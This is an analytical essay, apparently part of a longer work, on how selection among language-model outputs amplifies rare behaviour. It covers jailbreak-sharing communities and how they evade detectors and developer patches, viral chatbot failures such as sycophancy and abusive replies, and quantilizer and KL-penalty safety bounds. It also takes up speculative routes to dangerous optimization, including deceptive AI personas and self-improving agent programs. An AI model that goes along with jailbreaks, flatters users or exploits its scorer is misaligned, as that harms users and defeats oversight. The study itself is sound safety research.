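### One person choosing branches

A single person can select just as strongly by choosing among partial texts. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a writing tool, now known as Loom, that shows a language model's continuations as a branching tree. The writer reads several continuations of a passage, picks one and has the model continue from there. The writer can also return to an earlier branch.

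Ten successive choices among five continuations can make a text up to $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, times as likely. That is the same 23 bits as in the example with a million people, but the model has to write only 50 short continuations instead of ten million responses. Stepwise search requires the user to recognize a promising beginning, and fiction writers are well placed to do so because the aim is to satisfy their own taste.

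At many points in a text, the model gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing it to choose a different one usually produces nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell therefore let the tool add more branches to the tree where the model spreads its probability over several tokens.

Their five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The stories stayed coherent over long stretches, even though GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Some versions of the tool let users produce coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone". But the test had no comparison group, and users could also edit the text, so it doesn't show how much choosing among branches contributed. Someone who reads only the finished story can't judge what the model would have written without help, because they don't know how many branches the writer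 rejected.

### Jailbreak communities

The best-studied groups that select prompts are those that share jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model give responses its developer trained it to refuse. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, from 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts shared only one, but 28 kept revising and posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days.

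Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by wording into 131 clusters of close variants, which they call communities. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small clusters over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for each of the 11 larger clusters. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and attract variants while the others vanish. This is plausible, but a cluster with more posts will tend to span a longer period even if its prompts are no better.

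They also tested 55 prompts from the large clusters on questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, 69% with an average one and nearly 100% with the most effective one. Because the rate started at 41%, no prompt could raise it by more than a factor of about 2.4. It started that high partly because the model seldom refused questions on topics such as legal advice and political lobbying. The average results are therefore weak evidence of how far a shared prompt can raise the probability of a rare response.

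*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of the website JailbreakChat openly scored prompts by voting for those that worked and against those that failed. The site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. The net vote count roughly measures success, but it also favors prompts that have been near the top for a long time, because more people try them.

Piet and colleagues used these votes to simulate how the mix of jailbreaks changed during 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, which suggests that most new prompts resembled earlier ones. The votes may exaggerate this similarity because older popular prompts kept their place in the ranking.

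A prompt selected on one model may be much less useful on another. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial models on 198 items that online communities had shared between January and May 2025, and found only limited transfer between models. For any given prompt and model, repeated attempts predictably raise the chance of at least one success.

Creo and colleagues question whether communities are finding ever more elaborate jailbreaks. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations in a collection of 2.2 million conversations, some from dedicated groups. Only three of 36 comparisons of complexity showed even a small difference, and they conclude that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on how complex jailbreaks become. But they counted an attempt whenever an automatic classifier rated the user's text as toxic, which includes plain insults and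 leaves out polite requests for dangerous information. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had labeled as jailbreaks and found that they were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and growing longer. The two results are compatible, and the study by Creo and colleagues is weak evidence about the prompts that communities deliberately refine.

Developers can also make a community's prompts less effective by changing the model. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Some Discord users had foreseen this problem and asked others not to post their prompts on public sites, where more people could use them but the developer could also find them more easily. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

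### Historical ciphers

Users also select for good results. In the fall of 2026, they solved dozens of old ciphers with general-purpose AI models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that most of the ciphers on it had been solved since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

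One solution revealed the text of an 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image and had the text six hours later. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church says the result is trustworthy because a wrong key has practically no chance of producing coherent text that also fits the history. Tomokiyo then checked the solution.

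*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) is another example of how good this kind of scorer can be. Jaff asked a model to find and solve an old cipher. It chose two lines of 32 numbers each from a book by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart, where they come just after 32 numbered paragraphs. For each number in a line, the model went to the paragraph in the same position, counted that many words and took that word's first letter. The letters spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II, with 32 letters in each line.

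There are about $10^{91}$ strings of 64 letters. If readable English carries about 1.5 bits per letter, a common estimate, only about $10^{29}$ of them are readable. Wrong keys that produced random letters would then yield readable text about once in $10^{62}$ tries. With a scorer this strict, a model could test trillions of keys without finding a false solution by luck.

Solvers weaken the test when they allow exceptions. The model later solved a longer cipher by Urquhart, in which 44 of 275 readable letters came from a word one to three places away from the expected one. Jaff attributes these shifts to errors in the transcription. Allowing them gives a solver roughly 300 bits of freedom, but readable text of this length has a margin of nearly 900 bits over random letters. The solution is therefore still very unlikely to be an accident, even though nine other letters remain unreadable.

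Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributes the success to AI's strength in tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. One commenter linked to a claimed refutation, and another cited a report that the cipher is missing from the original 1653 edition. If a later editor added it, Urquhart would not be its author, but the key would still be correct.

It is harder to say how rare these solutions were. Jaff had tried other models for months without a verified solution, then got this one in 44 minutes. But Jaff had also told the model to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers and those that had defeated thousands of people, and let it look for one it could solve. One success on a cipher chosen this way doesn't give a success rate for old ciphers in general. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), historian Benjamin Breen likewise considers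 a clear test of the answer the most important condition for this kind of work.

Tomokiyo's list shrank quickly, which suggests that the newest models were fairly likely to produce many of the solutions and that people mainly had to ask. Church says historians often leave such ciphers alone because they have more important problems to solve. Without a count of failed attempts, though, we can't tell whether the models had a high success rate over few attempts or a low success rate over many.

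### Three widely shared episodes

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced declarations of love for a *New York Times* reporter during a two-hour conversation. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and limited sessions to five exchanges. It also said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If such responses came mostly from long conversations, they could have been common in those and still have affected fewer than 1% of all conversations. Microsoft did not say how many long conversations contained such responses.

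In November 2024, a student in Michigan who was using Google's Gemini for homework about older adults received a message that called the student a burden on society and ended by asking the student to die. Google called the response nonsensical, said it broke the company's rules, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones, but did not give a rate in its statement. One public case is not enough to determine whether such responses were extremely rare or occurred more often but were never posted by other recipients.

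The third episode involved common behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too flattering. The update changed the base distribution for everyone, so people could see the flattery in ordinary conversations, though the screenshots that spread most widely may have been extreme examples. All three episodes became famous, so fame is a poor guide to how often a chatbot produces a given kind of output.

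### What shared cases show about frequency

Suppose a model gives a billion responses, and one harmful response becomes public. If people post every harmful response, the probability of one is around one in a billion. If they post one in 10,000, it is around one in 100,000. Someone who sees only shared cases can't tell which estimate is closer without knowing how often people share them, which is usually as uncertain as the probability itself.

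People tend to share things that are new or stir strong feelings. Dai and colleagues found an example in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. At least 30.5% of the forum complaints they studied involved emotional support from ChatGPT or attachment to it, while an earlier OpenAI study put such uses at about 2% of messages. Estimating usage from the complaints would therefore have given a figure about 15 times too high. The complaints could still be important, since losing a companion may upset people more than losing a tool.

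Trends in posts can mislead as well. The share of posts about programming fell over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT for code had become routine or because programmers had moved to specialized forums. When a failure becomes famous, more people may look for it and post what they find, so the number of public cases may rise while the model's behavior stays the same.

Shared cases are still useful evidence because a single genuine one proves that the output is possible. Proving this requires the full conversation, since a screenshot may leave out an instruction to write exactly those words. If the user shares the prompt, a developer can run it a thousand times and measure its elicitation probability without knowing how many similar cases went unreported.

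Public cases also lead to fixes, as in all three episodes above. Developers don't need to know exactly how often a chatbot tells a student to die to decide that it shouldn't. But fixes prompted by posts tend to miss failures that people don't notice or don't find worth posting. People are less likely to post a chatbot's slightly wrong dose of medicine than its declaration of love, even if the wrong dose does more harm.

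Counting posts over time can reveal some problems before any single case becomes famous. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship started becoming more common soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a monitor that compares each topic with its own past frequency, and found that it would have raised an alarm by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. This method works even if the share of cases that people post is unknown, as long as that share stays roughly constant.

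## Whether a typical generator with strong selection is an atypical optimizer

A language model trained on human writing produces text that a person could plausibly have written. Suppose a community, a reward model or a proof checker keeps only one such text in a million. Each candidate is ordinary, but the system that generates and selects among them may not be. Some researchers expect this system to be about as predictable as its generator. Others expect it to behave like an optimizer, finding whatever scores highest by some measure, even if no person would have thought of it.

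### Why typical samples might be safe

People seldom do anything devastating, so an accurate imitation of people should seldom do so either. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a version of this for an imitator that can ask its human demonstrator what to do. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, a similar event remains unlikely with the imitator in control. The theorem holds however bad the event would be, so the designer doesn't have to list disasters in advance.

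Imitation also limits ability. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a model that predicts people can surpass everyone in its training data, for instance by predicting the work of a more capable person who might exist, but it can't surpass every conceivable human. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that a single sample from a model prompted to write as a good person is very unlikely to lead to a world takeover, and also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry.

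A developer who wants the chemistry solution has to select among outputs, which can also make disasters more likely. By the n-fold limit, best-of-n makes a disaster at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The quantilizer is designed around the same kind of limit.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in a 2016 conference paper, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best 10%. With $q = 1$, it samples from the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to outputs the base distribution can produce.

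Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of output $a$ and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs in the top fraction become $1/q$ times as likely, those below it get probability zero, and an output that straddles the boundary falls in between. So for every output,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be a cost that the score leaves out, such as harm to bystanders. The designer doesn't need to know this cost, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and summing over all outputs gives

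$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution.

Suppose one base sample in a billion would cause a catastrophe, and $q = 0.001$. If the cost function is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, the expected cost equals the chance of catastrophe, so the quantilizer's chance is at most $1/q = 1{,}000$ times the base rate, or one in a million. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophic output scores in the top 0.1%. If the score is independent of whether an output is catastrophic, the chance stays at one in a billion.

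Taylor also proved that no other method does better with so little information. If a method made even one output more than $1/q$ times as likely, all of the hidden cost might belong to that output, and the bound would fail. A method that keeps the bound for every possible cost must therefore stay within the $1/q$ limit for every output. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by making the top-ranked outputs $1/q$ times as likely.

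Best-of-1,000 has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$, because neither makes any output more than 1,000 times as likely. But best-of-1,000 approaches that factor only for the very best outputs, and it makes an output at the 99.9th percentile 368 times as likely. The quantilizer outscores an ordinary sample 99.95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000. Once a developer has estimated the threshold score from a large sample, the rewind-and-repeat procedure described earlier works as a quantilizer.

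Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real aim. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 human-controlled runs did much better than that agent, and better than an imitation of all the runs.

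In the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, quantilizers again beat the maximizing agent but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The pinball game was the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee applied. It had only 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games. The poor result may therefore reflect a lack of data more than a flaw in the principle.

### Where the guarantee weakens

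The bound on a quantilizer's risk is $1/q$ times the risk of the distribution it samples from, which in practice is a model of people. Suppose a careful person would never take some catastrophic action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000. With $q = 0.001$, the bound on the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Training would hardly correct the model's error, because it reduces the KL divergence between the person and the model averaged over what the person does, which here is only 0.00001 nats. The divergence averaged over what the model does is infinite, because the model sometimes does something the person never does.

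Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal imitator has this problem. In a situation unlike any in its data, it must assign some probability to people behaving in a new way, especially if the behavior is simple. Maximizing reward is simple to describe. They prove that once something unprecedented happens, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward is close to the imitator in KL divergence. That divergence is at most roughly the length of a program that describes the reward, the event and a number related to the imitator's predictions.

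If that program took 50 bits, the imitator would give the policy a probability of at least about $10^{-15}$. Ordinary sampling would practically never produce the policy, but 50 successive choices between two candidates could supply those 50 bits if the scorer favored the policy at each step. More training data help very little, because as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

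Cohen and colleagues studied KL penalties rather than quantilizers, but an unsafe base distribution undermines both. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, an open-weight model. The trained model exploited Mixtral's tendency to leave some probability on simple behavior. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain. Nobody can yet run such a model exactly, and the researchers had no good approximation to test.

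Hidden benefits can also break the guarantee. Suppose the top-ranked 0.1% of outputs each have a hidden cost of a million dollars, and all others have a hidden benefit of about $1,001. The average hidden cost is zero, so a bound of a thousand times the average is also zero, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ loses a million dollars every time. Carey proved that when hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

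The quantilizer's guarantee requires only that an action's hidden harm is never negative and has a finite average under the base distribution. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee disappears if the harm has no upper limit, which isn't quite right, but the worry is reasonable in practice because the bound can be very large. If one decision in a billion would kill eight billion people, the base distribution's expected toll is eight deaths per decision, and the quantilizer's bound is 1,000 times that, or 8,000.

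Such rare losses are also nearly impossible to estimate from records. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method that caps how many times more likely any action can be under a new policy than under a safe one. It reweights the safe policy's records to check whether the new policy's expected loss is acceptable. This works for losses that appear in the records. But if a million records contain no catastrophe, its probability under the safe policy could still be about three in a million. With a cap of 1,000, the new policy's risk could then be as high as 0.3% per decision.

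The factors multiply when an outcome requires several selected steps. Three successive choices, each with $q = 0.001$, can make a particular sequence up to a billion times as likely. If the catastrophe in the earlier example requires such a sequence, the bound allows its probability to reach 1. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition alone is less dangerous, since a thousand unrelated decisions, each with a one-in-a-million risk, have a combined risk of only 0.1%. The developer could instead quantilize whole plans, which keeps the factor at 1,000, but then the scorer has to judge a complete plan before anyone carries it out.

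### Power, danger and a biologist's best day

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generator to the same extent that it is more powerful. Suppose the generator writes as a capable biologist. With strong selection, the winning sample may come from that biologist having the best insight of their life, from a more capable biologist than is likely to exist, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, since a model that has read about such AIs can imitate them too. The post adds that selection is inefficient, because the number of samples needed grows as $1/q$, where $q$ is the top fraction of outputs being sampled, while the optimization gained grows only as $\log(1/q)$.

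Strong selection can produce outputs that look typical individually but form a track record unlike any human's. A 40-year career has about 10,000 working days, so best-of-10,000 gives roughly the best day's work of a career, assuming the scorer can recognize it. Any one such result is within the human range. But the system can produce one every time someone uses it, while for a person, the probability of ten such days in a row would be $10^{-40}$.

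One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter said they were never meant to make generative models safer, and expected an unsafe training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off between power and safety. The post's author agreed with another critic that useful bounds on hidden costs probably don't exist.

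The worst-case limits on power and danger rise together, but the actual results may not. With $q = 0.001$, a correct proof and a catastrophe can each become at most a thousand times as likely. If the scorer is a proof checker, correct proofs become a thousand times as likely, but catastrophic texts do so only if they also contain a correct proof. A scorer that rewards influence over people would be much more likely to raise both power and danger.

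### Dangerous outputs without a dangerous generator

The forum post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that strongly optimized outputs are dangerous even if the generator has no goals. It describes a text predictor with no wants, no memory and about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time. When a user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model recommends buying them online, and the user asks for a better way.

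This time the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, then for code to carry out each idea, and runs that code. The user in the story doesn't run the program. If they had, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, it would have grown into a network of programs that improve themselves and shut down less organized copies. The model did not have any of these outcomes as a goal. It gave a good answer to the question, and an agent (a program that acts toward a goal) was the most effective tool available.

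MIRI had discussed a similar problem, in which a system that only looks for good enough results might build a maximizer because a maximizer would deliver them. A quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution, but that likelihood can change. A commenter on the *Optimality is the tiger* post expected someone to build a tool that runs a model's code at the press of a button. Coding agents now do this routinely, so programs that run a model's code are probably much more likely under a model trained on recent text. A quantilizer based on that model would then offer less protection against them.

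The story is weaker evidence about typical generators than it seems, because its generator isn't typical. The post describes it as having better intuition than any human who has ever lived, so much of the optimizing had already happened in training. A weaker model could still produce the same program under selection if the scorer ranked answers by how many paperclips they would yield.

Another commenter objected that most extremely optimized outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision may take dangerous capabilities, but the result is only a number on paper. The author replied that the number is safe because the domain is so narrow, and that a book or a baseball could end the world if someone optimized it far enough. A defender of the post added that human life depends on many conditions staying within a narrow range, so pushing any one quantity to an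 extreme is likely to upset others. That argument is plausible for systems that reshape the physical world, but it does not fit selection tasks such as picking the funniest of a thousand jokes well.

A third critic rejected the separation between agency and optimization because, in practice, one has to keep thinking while carrying out a plan. The author answered that producing good next steps on request is different from taking them. This difference is little reassurance for a deployed system, since the program in the story turns suggested steps into actions with a few lines of code. Someone else pointed out that a model without wants can still predict people who have them.

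### Selection over many rounds of training

Neither post settles how much selection it takes to make the whole system atypical. Best-of-n applies at most $\log_2 n$ bits of selection, or about 10 for a thousand samples. With a human-like generator and a modest n, the system's outputs can't move far from the generator's distribution. Scoring partial outputs can add that many bits at every step, and training on selected outputs can add them in every round.

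*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to distill best-of-n selection into a model, which means training the model to produce best-of-n responses in a single try. For each prompt, the method draws samples from a reference copy of the model and ranks them with a reward model. It then makes the winning samples more likely in the trained model, which helps that model cover the whole range of good responses. It also has the trained model write its own responses and penalizes those that rank low among the reference samples, which concentrates the model on what best-of-n would return.

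Once the model imitates best-of-n, it can serve as the reference for another round. If a single reference sample scores no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)$, the best of $n$ samples does so with probability $F(y)^n$. Taking the best of $n$ samples from that new distribution gives

$$\left(F(y)^n\right)^n = F(y)^{n^2}$$

which is best-of-$n^2$ from the original model. After $M$ rounds, the result is best-of-$n^M$. The table shows the effect with $n = 2$ and perfect imitation in every round. Each of the last two columns assumes that the scorer ranks that class above everything else.

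| Rounds | Equivalent n | Class with base probability $10^{-6}$ | Catastrophe with base probability $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 65% | 0.1% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | practically certain | 66% |

A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see nothing alarming. Each round produces a model with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the previous one and makes no output more than twice as likely. The 30 divergences add up to only 5.8 nats, but the final model is 19.8 nats from the original. A safety test therefore has to compare the final model with the original or test the final model directly.

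Real training won't follow the table exactly. The practical version of the method draws two reference samples per prompt, which almost never include a one-in-a-million output. Training can therefore usually make that output more likely only indirectly, for example because it shares a style or a line of reasoning with winning responses. Depending on what it shares with them, a rare class of outputs could grow faster than in the table, or disappear.

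In experiments on summarizing news articles, repeated rounds with $n = 2$ or $4$ kept raising the reward, while the reward from a single round with $n$ up to 16 leveled off. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the KL divergence from the starting model grew steadily throughout training. This growth fits the calculation, since the logarithm of $2^M$ is proportional to $M$. Google DeepMind used the method for its Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues measured average reward and performance on standard tests, so their results don't show what happened to very rare outputs.

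A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* had suggested something similar as a possible safety measure, but was unsure whether it would be safer. The developer would keep asking the model for the research of a pretty good biologist, while training it on its own outputs so that the quality of its answers to that request gradually rose. The post's author hoped that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to an inhuman kind of model, but thought a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous system. The table gives some reason for that worry, because small steps combine into a very large factor.

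### Bits applied and bits needed

One way to judge these positions is to compare the bits of selection applied with the bits needed to reach the output class. A class with base probability $p$ needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The bits applied are at most the base-2 logarithm of the largest amplification the procedure allows. If this maximum is $k$ bits less than the class needs, the probability of the class after selection is at most $2^{-k}$.

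| Procedure | Output class | Bits needed | Most bits applied | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | one in a million | 20 | 10 | at most 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.001$ | one-in-a-billion catastrophe | 30 | 10 | at most 1 in a million |
| Three such quantilized steps | one-in-a-billion catastrophe | 30 | 30 | no useful limit |
| Six steps, 20 candidates each | one in a million | 20 | 26 | 46% with a perfect step scorer |
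| 30 ideal rounds of best-of-2 training | one-in-a-billion catastrophe | 30 | 30 | up to 66% |

In the first two rows, a typical generator limits the danger, provided the base probabilities are right, but in the other three it no longer does. This difference explains much of the disagreement, since people who picture a single best-of-n selection and people who picture long searches or repeated training can both be right.

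Selection can supply more bits than a class needs without making that class appear. In the section on stepwise search, the scorer that ranked text by a number computed from its letters used about a hundred bits without making any meaningful class more likely. The number of bits a class needs is also uncertain. A million samples without the class show only that it needs at least about 18 bits, and a different prompt can change the figure completely. Bits also don't measure harm. Picking ten correct digits of a wooden board's length from random digits takes about 33 bits, and the result is harmless.

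The most important omission is the information available to the scorer. A program that types random four-digit codes into a safe until it opens has no information about the right code, and the selection amounts to about 13 bits, the same as for the biologist's best day. A person could type any of the 10,000 codes but couldn't tell which one was right, because that information is in the lock. The argument that a model of humans can't exceed every conceivable human therefore doesn't extend to a system with an outside scorer, which may use information no human has to choose among candidates a human could write.

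AlphaGo's move 37 also represents about 13 bits of selection, based on the estimate that a human player would have chosen it with a probability of one in 10,000. That figure doesn't count what the value network had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. Similarly, a reward model trained on the winners of earlier rounds carries selection from those rounds into the next one. If the scorer has learned an error, selection favors outputs that exploit it.

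A developer therefore needs to know how the scorer learned its standard and whether people can check the winning outputs without relying on the scorer. If people use ordinary judgment to pick the best of a thousand human-like drafts, the generator's typicality is a fairly good reason to expect nothing very strange. It is a much weaker reason if the scorer learned from search or self-play, even if it chooses among only a thousand drafts.
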